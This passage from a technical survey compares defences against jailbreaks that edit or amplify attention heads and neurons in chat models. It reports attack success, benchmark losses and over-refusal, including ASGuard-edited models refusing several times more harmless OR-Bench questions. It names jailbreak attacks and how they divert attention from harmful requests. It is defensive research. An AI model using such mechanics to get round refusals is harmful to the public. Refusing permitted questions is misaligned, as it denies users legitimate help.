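*Attention Slipping* (Hu, Chen and Ho, 2025) applies Attention Sharpening to every head in every layer, without searching for the core request. The method divides the attention scores for the prompt's tokens by a temperature $T$ below 1 before the softmax, and keeps the total attention on the prompt unchanged. If one prompt token had twice the weight of another, it now has $2^{1/T}$ times as much, or 32 times at $T = 0.2$.

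The test set contained only jailbreaks that had already succeeded. Across four models, the average success rate fell from 100 to 51 percent, with final rates ranging from 28 percent on Gemma-2-9B to 75 percent on Mistral-7B. A judge preferred the models' ordinary answers to those of an older model 80.7 percent of the time, down from 83.2 percent. Lower temperatures blocked more attacks and reduced answer quality further.

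Sharpening a head's attention gives more weight to whatever it already attends to, which may be the attack text. Hu and colleagues acknowledge this and argue that the model may then miss the harmful request and write something harmless. That would make attacks succeed less often without strengthening refusal.

Both redirection methods are based on the observation that jailbreaks draw attention away from the request. Gautam and colleagues confirmed this shift in three models, using four kinds of jailbreak wrapper, but found that it was about the same size whether the model complied or refused. Loss of attention alone therefore can't explain why one attack works and another fails. They examined broad patterns across layers, so the few heads that DETAM selects could still differ between the two outcomes. An edit that draws attention to harmful words can also strengthen refusal even if the jailbreak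 didn't work through distraction.

### How strength behaves in each edit

When heads are removed entirely, the only setting left to adjust is how many to remove, and Yin, Leong and colleagues were already wary of generating text with 10 percent of heads removed. Partial scaling offers a range of strengths, but an experimenter who starts by halving a head's output and sees no change might wrongly conclude that the head is irrelevant.

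Redirection can change a head's output only so far, because however large $\beta$ becomes, the share of attention on the request can't exceed 100 percent, and the output is still an average of values already available to the head. Amplifying a head's output or adding a vector has no such limit. Most of the change from redirection also comes at low values of $\beta$. For a head that starts with 20 percent of its attention on the request, raising $\beta$ from 1 to 5 adds 36 percentage points, while raising it from 5 to 10 adds only 16. In DETAM's tests on Llama-2, attack success likewise fell quickly up to $\beta = 5$ and then levelled off.

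Editing more heads reduced attack success only up to a point. When Li, Jiang and Wei lowered the threshold from 0.25 to 0.15, which selects more heads, the success rate of an attack called DSN fell from 40 to 25 percent. In their main results, the same attack succeeded only 18 percent of the time on the unedited model, so the two tests must have used different set-ups, and the trend is more informative than the levels. When they selected still more heads, measured attack success rose again. The model had begun to produce incoherent text, and the keyword count treated any reply without a refusal phrase as a successful attack. The rise therefore doesn't prove that the model gave more harmful answers, but editing too many heads could ruin its output even when the change to each head was bounded.

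## Amplifying heads by a fixed factor

The simplest way to strengthen a head is to multiply its output by a constant. In their 2025 workshop paper *How to Make LLMs Safer?*, Chu, Sun and Weng did this to detection heads and refusal heads together. Llama-3-8B's safety rate rose from 77 to 99 percent against GCG and from 15 to 99 percent against ADV-LLM.

Chu and colleagues published a much fuller account, *From Detection to Refusal*, in September 2026. They tested six chat models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, added a group of MLP neurons to the edit, and measured safety over a grid of shares and strengths. They also ran MMLU at a few points on the grid, which provides the most direct measurement of how much capability a model loses when the edit is wider or stronger.

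### The scaling rule

The edit multiplies each head's block of the output projection by a factor that depends on the head's group:

$$W_O^{\ell,h} \leftarrow \alpha_{\ell,h}\,W_O^{\ell,h}, \qquad \alpha_{\ell,h} = \begin{cases}\alpha_{\text{det}} & \text{for detection heads}\\ \alpha_{\text{ref}} & \text{for refusal heads}\\ 1 & \text{for all other heads.}\end{cases}$$

The standard setting is a share of 3 percent with both factors at 2. The wording is ambiguous, but this almost certainly means 3 percent for each group, or up to 6 percent of the model's heads, because the team ranks the two groups on separate scores and, in a test of ranking stability, takes the top 3 percent of all heads as refusal heads alone.

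In Llama-3-8B, that is 31 detection heads and 31 refusal heads out of 1,024. Qwen2.5-7B has 28 layers of 28 heads, according to *Hallucinated Span Detection with Multi-View Attention Features* (2025), so each group has about 24 heads out of 784. The team doesn't report how many heads belong to both groups. Probably few do, since the detection heads are mostly in early and middle layers and the refusal heads are mostly in late ones.

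All six models are small, and the experiments don't show whether 3 percent per group would also suit a large model. The largest model in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* has 126 layers of 128 heads, so 3 percent per group would be 484 heads of each kind.

The neurons work in much the same way as the heads. An MLP's output is a sum with one term per neuron:

$$\mathrm{MLP}_\ell = \sum_j a_{\ell,j}\, w_{\ell,j} .$$

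Here $a_{\ell,j}$ is the neuron's activation, a single number that depends on the input, and $w_{\ell,j}$ is a fixed vector stored in the weights. Because an MLP works on each position separately, a neuron can only respond to information that attention heads have already brought to that position. Chu and colleagues rank neurons by the same refusal alignment score they use for refusal heads. They call the top neurons safety neurons and multiply each one's $w_{\ell,j}$ by $\alpha_{\text{saf}}$. The standard setting is $\alpha_{\text{saf}} = 1.5$ for the top 1 percent of neurons, which is thousands of neurons in a 7-billion-parameter model.

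### Amplifying one group or several

The team first tested each group by itself at the standard setting. Each cell gives the safety rate against GCG, then against ADV-LLM.

| Model | Unedited | Detection heads | Refusal heads | Both head groups | Neurons | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 72 / 14 | 97 / 37 | 92 / 54 | 99 / 89 | 96 / 23 | 97 / 27 |
| Llama-2-7B | 55 / 10 | 68 / 79 | 75 / 57 | 87 / 92 | 70 / 44 | 95 / 99 |
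| Mistral-7B | 40 / 9 | 79 / 26 | 65 / 16 | 86 / 48 | 66 / 12 | 87 / 68 |
| Guanaco-7B | 6 / 10 | 8 / 17 | 18 / 26 | 30 / 41 | 22 / 44 | 45 / 71 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 27 / 3 | 52 / 4 | 46 / 4 | 56 / 12 | 88 / 41 | 89 / 43 |
| Qwen3-4B | 53 / 8 | 91 / 50 | 88 / 15 | 93 / 19 | 91 / 42 | 100 / 29 |

Doubling both groups of heads worked better than doubling either one in 11 of the 12 comparisons. The exception is Qwen3-4B against ADV-LLM, where doubling the detection heads alone reached 50 percent and adding the refusal heads cut this to 19 percent. Like the drop in Llama-3-8B when the edit also included the neurons, this shows that adding a group of components that helps on its own can reduce the gain from the others, even at moderate strength.

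Qwen2.5-7B shows a different pattern. Head scaling did almost nothing for it against ADV-LLM, and the neurons accounted for nearly all of the gain.

A model's safety rate can rise without the model refusing more often. As a check on Llama Guard, the team also counted answers that contained a refusal phrase, using a generous list that includes words like "However" and "Instead". For Llama-3-8B with both head groups doubled, both measures were 99 percent against GCG. But on plain harmful requests, Guanaco-7B's safety rate rose from 64 to 85 percent while the share of its answers with a refusal phrase fell from 57 to 48 percent. Against GCG, Llama Guard rated 30 percent of Guanaco's answers safe, but only 7 percent contained a refusal phrase. Much of Guanaco's improvement seems to come from answers that were harmless for other reasons, such as being vague, off-topic or garbled.

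### The grid of shares and strengths

For the main grid, Chu and colleagues did not change the neurons. They tried shares of 1, 3 and 5 percent per group and set each of the two factors to 2, 3 or 4, giving 27 settings per model. The table shows safety rates against GCG for three of the models, with the rates at 1, 3 and 5 percent in each cell.

| Detection factor, refusal factor | Llama-3-8B | Guanaco-7B | Qwen3-4B |
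|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 72 | 6 | 53 |
| 2, 2 | 91 / 99 / 99 | 7 / 28 / 50 | 90 / 94 / 93 |
| 2, 3 | 91 / 90 / 68 | 10 / 50 / 71 | 91 / 94 / 9 |
| 2, 4 | 91 / 49 / 2 | 21 / 48 / 27 | 97 / 28 / 9 |
| 3, 2 | 99 / 100 / 98 | 13 / 39 / 65 | 96 / 59 / 6 |
| 3, 3 | 94 / 86 / 53 | 10 / 59 / 48 | 92 / 9 / 4 |
| 3, 4 | 86 / 42 / 2 | 25 / 26 / 6 | 99 / 2 / 10 |
| 4, 2 | 90 / 98 / 34 | 15 / 51 / 55 | 92 / 2 / 6 |
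| 4, 3 | 79 / 69 / 2 | 13 / 37 / 4 | 96 / 2 / 8 |
| 4, 4 | 28 / 8 / 1 | 25 / 6 / 16 | 99 / 2 / 10 |

Safety falls sharply when the edit is too strong. At a 3 percent share, Llama-3-8B's safety rate is 99 percent with both factors at 2, 86 percent with both at 3 and 8 percent with both at 4. Twelve of Llama-3-8B's 27 settings and 14 of Qwen3-4B's leave the model less safe than no edit.

The fall can be abrupt. At a 5 percent share, raising Qwen3's refusal factor from 2 to 3 drops the model from 93 to 9 percent. Repeated runs of the same setting differ by a few points, so the small differences near the top of the table mean little. Noise can't explain drops as large as Qwen3's.

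The next table shows averages over all six models for the nine settings where both factors are equal. For comparison, the unedited average is 42 percent. The number in brackets is the damage predicted by the rough rule for small edits, assuming the heads' remainders are unrelated. It equals the share multiplied by $(\alpha-1)^2$.

| Share per group | Both factors 2 | Both factors 3 | Both factors 4 |
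|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 62 (1) | 66 (4) | 41 (9) |
| 3% | 74 (3) | 39 (12) | 5 (27) |
| 5% | 79 (5) | 22 (20) | 7 (45) |

Editing more heads improves average safety when the factor is 2 and reduces it when the factor is 3. The predicted damage, shown in brackets, tracks safety surprisingly well. Safety is above the unedited average where predicted damage is 5 or less, slightly below it at 9 and 12, and very low from 20 upwards.

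If the remainders overlapped completely, doubling 5 percent of the heads would do nearly three times as much damage as quadrupling 1 percent. But doubling gave 79 percent safety and quadrupling gave 41 percent. This suggests that the remainders are mostly unrelated, though it doesn't prove it. The lower-ranked heads may instead have smaller outputs, so that including them in the edit disturbs the model less than their number suggests.

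The results also vary widely between models, which the averages don't show. With both factors at 4 and a 1 percent share, the safety rate against GCG is 5 percent for Llama-2-7B and 99 percent for Qwen3-4B.

### No single best setting

The highest safety rate against GCG comes at a different place on the grid for almost every model:

| Model | Best share per group | Detection, refusal factors | Best rate | Rate at the standard setting |
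|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 3% | 3, 2 | 100 | 99 |
| Llama-2-7B | 1% | 4, 2 | 98 | 85 |
| Mistral-7B | 5% | 2, 2 | 89 | 84 |
| Guanaco-7B | 5% | 2, 3 | 71 | 28 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 5% | 2, 2 | 57 | 54 |
| Qwen3-4B | 1% | 3 or 4, 4 | 99 | 94 |

The standard setting is a reasonable compromise. Its rate is within 5 points of the best in four models and far from the best only in Guanaco.

Models also differ in which group of heads tolerates more amplification. At a 3 percent share, Llama-3-8B stays at 98 percent with a detection factor of 4 and a refusal factor of 2, but drops to 49 percent when the two are swapped. Qwen3-4B is more sensitive to the detection factor, scoring 2 percent with the detection factor at 4 and 28 percent after the swap. The large detection factor that Llama-3-8B tolerates would therefore ruin Qwen3-4B.

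The edit's effect also depends on the attack. With both factors at 2 and a share of 1 percent, Llama-3-8B's safety rate is 91 percent against GCG but only 13 percent against ADV-LLM, about the same as without the edit. Increasing the share to 3 percent raises the ADV-LLM rate to 89 percent. Someone who tuned the edit on GCG alone could easily have chosen too small a share.

The grid also omits weaker edits. Both factors start at 2, so no setting uses a factor such as 1.5 or amplifies only one group. This omission matters for Qwen3-4B, where doubling the detection heads alone gave 50 percent against ADV-LLM and the best of the grid's 27 settings gave only 47 percent.

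### What a collapsed safety rate means

When Llama-3-8B's safety rate falls to 8 percent, some of the other 92 percent of answers may be gibberish that the judge flagged because the request was harmful, rather than usable instructions. Chu and colleagues had a person label 100 answers to GCG prompts without knowing which came from edited models. At the settings the team had chosen for use, the person judged 94 percent of the edited models' answers safe, while Llama Guard judged 78 percent of the same answers safe. The person was told to count incoherent text as safe, so incoherent answers that Llama Guard flagged may explain some of the gap.

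The heavily edited models rarely refused. Llama Guard would normally pass a refusal, so when it passes only 8 percent of answers, few of the answers can have been refusals. The edit therefore failed to strengthen refusals, but the danger to the public depends on whether the answers were harmful or merely broken, and the grid doesn't show which they were.

### Large factors on very few heads

Deng and colleagues amplified far fewer heads by larger factors in their study of the continuation jailbreak. When they scaled single safety heads in Llama-2-7B, attack success fell steeply at first, but factors above 4 brought little improvement. They also multiplied one, two and three safety heads by 5. On MaliciousInstruct, attack success fell from 58 percent to 41 percent with one head, 25 percent with two and 16 percent with three. On JailbreakBench, it fell from 26 percent to 21 percent with one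 head and 14 percent with two, then rose slightly to 16 percent with three.

Three heads are only 0.3 percent of the model's heads. Multiplying them by 5 is, by the rough rule, a slightly smaller edit than doubling 6 percent of the heads, which may be why such a large factor didn't wreck the model's defences. But the 32-token limit on answers would have hidden any damage that builds up over a longer text.

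In Deng and colleagues' test with reversed replies, multiplying Qwen2.5-7B's safety heads by a large factor kept it from following the instruction to accept harmful requests. The unedited model classified 97 percent of these requests correctly. The figure was 93 percent at a factor of 3, 57 percent at 4 and 45 percent at 5. The researchers concluded that the amplified heads made the model refuse even when it was told to accept. A test at a factor of 3 would have given little warning of the drop at 4.

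### The cost on MMLU

Chu and colleagues measured MMLU at three of the 27 grid settings. Each cell below gives the MMLU score, then the grid's safety rate against GCG. Where the two factors differ, the detection factor comes first.

| Model | Unedited | 3%, factors 2 and 2 | 3%, factors 3 and 2 | 5%, factors 2 and 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 66.58 / 72 | 63.34 / 99 | 57.34 / 100 | 54.92 / 99 |
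| Llama-2-7B | 47.63 / 55 | 44.37 / 85 | 38.14 / 91 | 43.11 / 87 |
| Mistral-7B | 59.14 / 40 | 55.00 / 84 | 47.66 / 88 | 51.84 / 89 |
| Guanaco-7B | 33.77 / 6 | 34.97 / 28 | 33.42 / 39 | 33.46 / 50 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 74.02 / 27 | 72.46 / 54 | 71.61 / 45 | 71.42 / 57 |
| Qwen3-4B | 72.63 / 53 | 70.26 / 94 | 43.47 / 59 | 55.10 / 93 |

The average loss is 2.2 points at the standard setting. Raising the detection factor by one step increases it to 10.4 points, and widening the share by one step increases it to 7.3.

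Capability can fall substantially before safety does. In Qwen3-4B, widening the edit from 3 to 5 percent hardly changes the safety rate but lowers MMLU by 15 points. Random guessing scores 25, so the model loses a third of the margin above chance it had at 3 percent. Llama-3-8B's safety rate also stays at 99 percent while its MMLU drops by more than 8 points. Someone tuning these models on safety alone would therefore have no reason to choose the narrower edit.

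The table shows capability and safety falling together in only one case, Qwen3 with a detection factor of 3, where the MMLU score falls to 43.47 and the safety rate against GCG drops from 94 to 59 percent. The team never ran MMLU at the settings where Llama-3's safety collapsed, so the evidence that over-editing ruins both at once comes mainly from Qwen3.

Guanaco's MMLU score barely changes, but it was only 9 points above guessing before the edit, so it had little room to fall.

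The capability lost when a larger edit improves safety varies widely between models. Against ADV-LLM, raising the factor or amplifying a larger share of heads increases Llama-3's safety rate from 89 to 97 percent, but MMLU falls by 6 points with the higher factor and 8.4 with the larger share. Mistral-7B does much better with the larger share, which raises its safety rate from 48 to 77 percent and lowers MMLU by 3.2 points. The higher factor raises the rate only to 55 percent and lowers MMLU by 7.3 points.

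No setting in the later grid matches the 99 percent that the 2025 workshop paper reported for Llama-3 against ADV-LLM. The two closest settings reach 97 percent, but they lower the model's MMLU score by 9 and 12 points relative to the original. The earlier edit may have lowered MMLU by a similar amount, unless its attack prompts were easier.

### How well the rough rule fits

The three MMLU settings allow a second test of the rule. Suppose the two groups cause one unit of unrelated damage each when both factors are 2. Raising the detection factor to 3 would increase that group's damage to $(3-1)^2 = 4$ units, so the total would rise from 2 to 5, or 2.5 times as much. If the detection heads caused all the damage, the total would quadruple.

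The MMLU loss grew by a factor of 2.9 in Llama-3-8B and Llama-2-7B, and 2.8 in Mistral-7B. These increases would be consistent with detection heads causing about 60 percent of the damage at the standard setting, which is plausible for heads so early in the network. The loss grew by a factor of only 1.5 in Qwen2.5-7B, and by a factor of 12 in Qwen3-4B.

Raising the share of amplified heads from 3 to 5 percent should multiply the damage by 1.7 if the remainders are unrelated and by 2.8 if they overlap completely. The damage grew by a factor of 1.4 in Llama-2, 1.7 in Qwen2.5 and 1.8 in Mistral, close to the lower prediction. It grew by a factor of 3.6 in Llama-3 and 7.4 in Qwen3, more than complete overlap would produce.

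The rule doesn't exactly describe exam accuracy, and ratios of small losses are unreliable, but Qwen3 is too far off for these problems to fully explain the gap. It seems to have crossed a threshold where later layers stopped processing the altered residual stream properly. Its loss at the standard setting was only 2.4 points, which gave no indication that the threshold was so close.

The three measurements also leave out some of the most promising settings. With a share of 1 percent, a detection factor of 4 and a refusal factor of 2, Llama-2 reached 98 percent against GCG and 95 percent against ADV-LLM, both higher than at the standard setting. The MMLU scores at a share of 1 percent are all unknown.

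There is also no fixed limit on the share of heads that scaling can safely change. Obidov and colleagues, whose multipliers adapt to each prompt, found that attack rejection peaks when 20 to 30 percent of heads are edited, and that MMLU scores largely hold steady.

### Behind the average loss

In their summary, Chu and colleagues report that safety against GCG rose 26.5 points, from 43.2 to 69.7 percent, while scores on four benchmarks fell by an average of 1.7 points. The benchmarks are MMLU, HellaSwag (choosing the most plausible ending to a passage), PIQA (choosing the better way to do something physical) and Winogrande (working out what a pronoun refers to). The detailed scores give a slightly larger average loss of 2.0 points, and the individual results are very uneven.

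| Model | MMLU | HellaSwag | PIQA | Winogrande | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | −3.5 | −0.5 | −1.3 | −0.6 | 10.05 → 10.85 |
| Llama-2-7B | −3.7 | −1.4 | −1.1 | −4.8 | 11.62 → 18.35 |
| Mistral-7B | −3.4 | −0.8 | −1.6 | −2.1 | 9.90 → 10.90 |
| Guanaco-7B | −0.1 | −0.7 | −0.7 | +0.6 | 10.51 → 11.70 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −2.8 | −0.6 | −7.7 | −5.4 | 9.41 → 13.00 |
| Qwen3-4B | −3.5 | −1.0 | −1.5 | −0.5 | 13.07 → 15.94 |

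Five of the six models lost about 3 points or more on MMLU. The average loss is lower partly because HellaSwag scores hardly changed. Guanaco, the least safe model after editing, also lowers the average loss, which is 2.4 points without it.

Qwen2.5-7B is the most worrying case because its MMLU scores looked stable, yet it lost 7.7 points on PIQA. Guessing earns 50 percent on PIQA, so the model lost about a quarter of its margin above chance. MMLU was the only capability test at the other grid settings, and for this model it poorly predicted results on the other tests.

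Chu and colleagues call the increases in perplexity modest, which is fair for Llama-3, Mistral and Guanaco, where perplexity rose by 8 to 11 percent. But it rose by 22 percent for Qwen3, 38 percent for Qwen2.5 and 58 percent for Llama-2. All four accuracy tests are multiple-choice, so they don't measure whether the models' longer answers got worse.

It isn't entirely clear which edit these scores belong to. The team says it used the best version for each model, which for Llama-3 means editing heads without neurons. But the MMLU score in this comparison, 63.12, is the one it reports elsewhere for heads and neurons together, while heads alone scored 63.34. The scores of Llama-2, Mistral, Guanaco and Qwen2.5 also match the version with neurons, but Qwen3 scores 69.16 here and 67.75 in the neuron tests. The perplexity figures therefore probably include the effect of the neurons, though the gaps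 in MMLU are small. The team gives no perplexity for an edit to heads alone.

### Amplifying the neurons further

In a second grid, the team kept both groups of heads at the standard setting and varied the share of neurons amplified (1, 2 or 3 percent) and the factor (1.5, 2 or 2.5). Qwen2.5-7B, which never got above 32 percent against ADV-LLM at any head setting, reached 43 percent with 1 percent of its neurons at a factor of 1.5 and 100 percent at a factor of 2. Raising the factor from 1.5 to 2 lowered its MMLU score by only 0.1 points, but the team didn't repeat PIQA, the test on which this model had already lost the most. Guanaco reached 91 percent against GCG and 89 percent against ADV-LLM with 3 percent of its neurons at a factor of 2.5, but the team didn't measure MMLU for any setting with that factor.

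The results for Llama-3-8B were very different. With 1 percent of neurons amplified, its safety rate against GCG was 98 percent at a factor of 1.5, 72 percent at 2 and 9 percent at 2.5. Raising the factor from 1.5 to 2 also lowered its MMLU score from 63.12 to 55.54. The same increase lowered the other five models' scores by at most 1.3 points.

The share of neurons amplified mattered much less than the factor. At a factor of 2, raising the share from 1 to 3 percent changed MMLU by less than 1.4 points in every model. At 2.5, the wider edits did less harm to Llama-3, whose safety rate against GCG was 44 percent with 2 percent of its neurons amplified and 39 percent with 3 percent. This doesn't fit a simple rule that each added component causes more disturbance, and the team doesn't explain it.

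## Learning which heads to scale and by how much

Fixed amplification applies the same factor to every head in a group, and an experimenter has to find a good one by trial. Training can instead set separate multipliers for each head while the model's own weights stay frozen. ASGuard chooses the heads first and then learns their multipliers, while AttentionSwitch learns both together. AttentionSwitch edits 20 percent of a model's heads with almost no average loss on MMLU, which is surprising because editing much smaller shares reduced capability in the tests by Chu and colleagues.

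### ASGuard and the past-tense jailbreak

Some chat models refuse a harmful request phrased in the present tense ("How do I make this?") but answer it when it is phrased in the past tense ("How did people make this?"). *ASGuard* (Park, Park and Kang, 2025; published at ICLR 2026) aims to fix this one weakness by editing the attention heads responsible for it.

The team reworded each of 100 harmful requests 20 times and had GPT-4.1 judge the answers. They then treated the model as a graph, in which heads and MLPs are the nodes and an edge carries one component's output to a later one. To score the edge from $u$ to $v$, they compared the model's activations on a past-tense prompt, $z^{\text{past}}$, with those on its present-tense version, $z^{\text{pres}}$:

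$$\text{score}(u\to v) = \bar g_v\cdot\big(z^{\text{past}}_u - z^{\text{pres}}_u\big) .$$

The gradient $\bar g_v$ measures how strongly the model's output responds to a small change in the receiving component's input. The team averaged it over 100 steps between the two sets of activations. The score estimates the effect of patching the edge without a separate run for every edge.

Park and colleagues built one set of graphs from attacks that worked and another from requests the model refused in both tenses. They selected the heads that were important only in the first set, which left 7 to 11 heads per model (11 of 1,024 in Llama-3.1-8B). Switching off those 11 heads lowered attack success from 42 to 29 percent, while switching off random heads lowered it by only 1 or 2 points.

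Scaling worked better than removal. Each selected head gets a vector $s_h$ with one multiplier for each number in its output:

$$z'_h = s_h \odot z_h ,$$

where $\odot$ multiplies the two vectors number by number. Training adjusts these vectors, 1,408 numbers in total for Llama, so that the model answers the jailbreaks with a refusal. The vectors are fixed, so the team can fold them into the weights.

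In the last step, which the team calls preventative fine-tuning, they attach an exaggerated version of the vectors, fine-tune the model's own weights on refusals, and then remove the vectors. This is meant to make the model learn to refuse without relying on the vulnerable heads. The finished model contains no head edit, so only the "scaling only" column below measures the effect of one. Each cell gives the success rate of past-tense attacks, the MMLU score, and the percentage of harmless but suspicious-looking OR-Bench questions that the model refused.

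| Model | Heads | Unedited | Scaling only | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11 | 42 / 68.2 / 28.9 | 13 / 64.3 / 66.2 | 8 / 68.2 / 66.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7 | 51 / 74.2 / 12.9 | 37 / 73.1 / 42.6 | 8 / 74.0 / 70.5 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 9 | 38 / 72.2 / 70.5 | 26 / 50.3 / 72.4 | 19 / 72.2 / 88.0 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 10 | 28 / 60.5 / 43.5 | 17 / 59.5 / 48.8 | 9 / 60.6 / 69.2 |

The full method cut attack success from 42 to 8 percent in Llama and from 51 to 8 percent in Qwen, and MMLU scores barely changed. The models lost utility by refusing more of the harmless questions, more than twice as many as before in Llama and more than five times as many in Qwen.

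Scaling alone lowered Gemma's MMLU score by 22 points, even though it changed only nine heads. Editing a small share of heads therefore doesn't guarantee a small loss in capability. The training may be partly responsible for the drop, because it rewarded refusals of jailbreaks, included no harmless prompts, and did not limit the size of the multipliers.

Training and testing both used rewordings of the same 100 requests, so the past-tense results are probably better than they would be on new requests. But the repaired Llama model also resisted attacks it had not trained on. GCG's success rate fell from 15 to 1 percent, and that of LogiBreak, which rewrites requests in formal logic, fell from 30 to 15 percent.

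Park and colleagues repeated the procedure in Llama with ten random heads from outside the graphs. With scaling alone, the random heads lowered attack success to 25 percent, compared with 13 percent for the selected heads. They also had smaller side effects, with an MMLU score of 67.4 and 43.3 percent of the harmless OR-Bench questions refused. The selected heads had a clearer advantage after fine-tuning. The version with random heads reached 5 percent attack success but refused 89 percent of the harmless questions, compared with 8 and 66.8 percent for the selected heads.

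### A multiplier computed from the query

AttentionSwitch, the method of Obidov and colleagues, gives each selected head one multiplier at a time but lets it change from token to token. The multiplier depends on the head's query. For head $h$ in layer $\ell$ at token $t$,

$$\alpha_{\ell h t} = \exp\!\left[\lambda \tanh\!\left(\frac{\tilde q_{\ell h t}^{\top} w_{\ell h}}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}} + b_{\ell h}\right)\right], \qquad \lambda = \log 5 ,$$

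where $\tilde q$ is the query rescaled to a standard length, and training sets the vector $w$ and the number $b$ separately for each head.

The function $\tanh$ turns any number into one between −1 and 1, so the exponent stays between $-\log 5$ and $\log 5$. The multiplier therefore stays between 1/5 and 5 for any query, and the edit can't switch a head off. If the expression inside $\tanh$ is 0, the multiplier is 1 and the head is unchanged. A value of 0.46 doubles the head's output, −0.46 halves it, and 1 multiplies it by about 3.4.

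The rescaling gives $\tilde q$ a length of $\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}$, which cancels the square root in the formula and leaves the length of $w$ times the cosine of the angle between $w$ and the query, plus $b$. The multiplier therefore depends on the query's direction, not its length. If a head's queries point in different directions on harmful and harmless prompts, training can find a $w$ that separates them, so the same head can be strong on one prompt and weak on another.

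A controller for 20 percent of the heads in Llama-3.1-8B, a model with 8 billion weights, has only about 26,000 trained values. Each head needs 129, one more than the 128 numbers in its query.

AttentionSwitch scales the heads only while the model reads the prompt. All heads run at normal strength while the model writes its answer, but the edit still affects the answer because the heads attend to the prompt's stored keys and values, which the edit has altered in layers after the scaled heads. The edit also acts directly on the first word of the answer, which the model computes at the last prompt token. Scaling a head in the final layer can change only that first word, because no layers follow it. Restricting the edit to the prompt also saves time. Generating an answer took 202 milliseconds on average, compared with 197 for the unedited models.

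### Choosing exactly K heads by training

Lai, Fraser and Titov (2025), in *Joint Localization and Activation Editing for Low-Resource Fine-Tuning*, had already trained the choice of heads and the edit together, though to improve models at ordinary tasks rather than to make them refuse. Their method, JoLA, gives each head a scaling vector $s$, an added vector $v$, and two gates between 0 and 1:

$$z' = (1 + g_s\, s)\odot z + g_v\, v .$$

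When both gates are 0, the head is unedited. The training loss includes a penalty on the expected number of open gates, so gates stay open only where the edit reduces the rest of the loss by more than the added penalty. The experimenter sets the size of the penalty, which determines how many heads are edited.

AttentionSwitch fixes the number of heads, $K$, in advance. Every head $j$ has a trainable score $a_j$. On each training step, the method adds a random number $\gamma_j$ to every score and edits the $K$ heads with the highest totals:

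$$M_j = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } a_j+\gamma_j \text{ is among the } K \text{ largest}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases} \qquad z'_j = \big[1 + M_j(\alpha_j - 1)\big]\,z_j .$$

The random numbers come from the Gumbel distribution. With this noise, a head whose score is 1 point below another's still ranks above it 27 percent of the time, so training keeps trying heads that started with low scores. The lower-scoring head is tried less often as the gap between their scores grows.

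Selecting the top $K$ heads provides no useful gradient for training, because a small change in a score usually leaves the selection unchanged. The method therefore uses the strict selection when it runs the model and a smooth substitute, $K\,\mathrm{softmax}((a+\gamma)/\tau)$, when it computes gradients. The temperature $\tau$ controls how strongly the substitute concentrates on the top heads.

Training has three stages. For the first 8 passes through the data, the method scales all the heads and learns only the multipliers. For the next 12, it learns the scores and the multipliers together. It then drops the noise, keeps the $K$ heads with the highest scores, and refines their multipliers for 8 more passes.

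Half of the training examples are harmful prompts paired with refusals in the model's own style, and half are harmless prompts paired with the unedited model's answers. The training loss therefore penalises the edit when it makes those answers less likely. ASGuard's scaling step has no such penalty. Obidov and colleagues used either 30 or 120 examples in total, and training on 30 took about a minute on average.

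Such small numbers could make the selection unreliable. When Lai and colleagues tried an older method that also picks the top $K$ heads with Gumbel noise, it did worse than their gates, which they attributed to noisy gradients from small datasets. But AttentionSwitch gave steady results when its developers retrained it with three different random seeds. Attack rejection averaged 96.7 percent, almost exactly the original figure. Pairs of runs on the same model shared 71 to 79 percent of their selected heads on average, compared with the 20 percent expected by chance. At least a fifth of the selected heads therefore changed between runs with no loss of safety, so many heads must be roughly interchangeable.

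### Results at 20 percent

Obidov and colleagues tested five models on 2,115 harmful prompts, divided equally among nine kinds of attack. One kind was the undisguised request, and six did not appear in the training examples. The table gives each model's rejection rate on these prompts and its MMLU score, both with AttentionSwitch editing 20 percent of the heads.

| Model | Rejected, unedited | Rejected, 30 examples | Rejected, 120 examples | MMLU, unedited | MMLU, 30 examples | MMLU, 120 examples |
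|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 87.5 | 99.6 | 99.4 | 53.13 | 53.63 | 53.13 |
| DeepSeek-7B | 61.7 | 92.1 | 98.5 | 49.15 | 49.50 | 49.22 |
| OpenChat-3.5-7B | 43.2 | 91.6 | 97.4 | 63.53 | 64.03 | 64.53 |
| Vicuna-13B | 77.8 | 99.8 | 100.0 | 50.43 | 48.79 | 48.79 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85.8 | 99.9 | 100.0 | 72.15 | 72.65 | 72.65 |
| Average | 71.2 | 96.6 | 99.1 | 57.68 | 57.72 | 57.66 |

The gains are largest in the models that were weakest to begin with. OpenChat rejected fewer than half of the harmful prompts before the edit and more than 90 percent after training on 15 harmful and 15 harmless examples. The examples didn't have to include jailbreaks. Average rejection was 96.4 percent after training on only plain harmful requests and harmless ones.

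The average MMLU score changed by less than a tenth of a point. Vicuna lost 1.6 points, but each score has a standard error of about 1.3, so that loss may be chance. The size of those errors implies a test of about 1,400 questions, a tenth of the full exam. A test that size is enough to rule out a drop like the one Chu and colleagues measured, but not a loss of about a point in any one model.

The test set-up also affects how large the measured loss can be. Unedited Llama-3.1-8B scored 53 here and 68 in the tests by Park and colleagues, so the two teams must have run the exam differently. A model that starts closer to 25, the score expected from guessing, has less room to fall.

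### From 1 percent of heads to all of them

Obidov and colleagues retrained AttentionSwitch at 11 different shares to see how much the share matters. The table shows averages over the five models. The last two columns also average over the three training set sizes.

| Heads edited | Rejected, 30 examples | Rejected, 60 examples | Rejected, 120 examples | Rejected, average | Harmless prompts answered, average |
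|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 77.55 | 81.80 | 85.76 | 81.70 | 98.49 |
| 10% | 93.23 | 97.88 | 98.18 | 96.43 | 97.21 |
| 20% | 96.58 | 98.69 | 99.05 | 98.11 | 97.24 |
| 30% | 96.43 | 98.68 | 99.28 | 98.13 | 97.33 |
| 40% | 96.08 | 98.40 | 99.09 | 97.86 | 97.39 |
| 50% | 95.41 | 97.54 | 98.69 | 97.21 | 97.60 |
| 60% | 94.52 | 97.23 | 98.27 | 96.67 | 97.57 |
| 70% | 93.45 | 97.07 | 97.91 | 96.14 | 97.67 |
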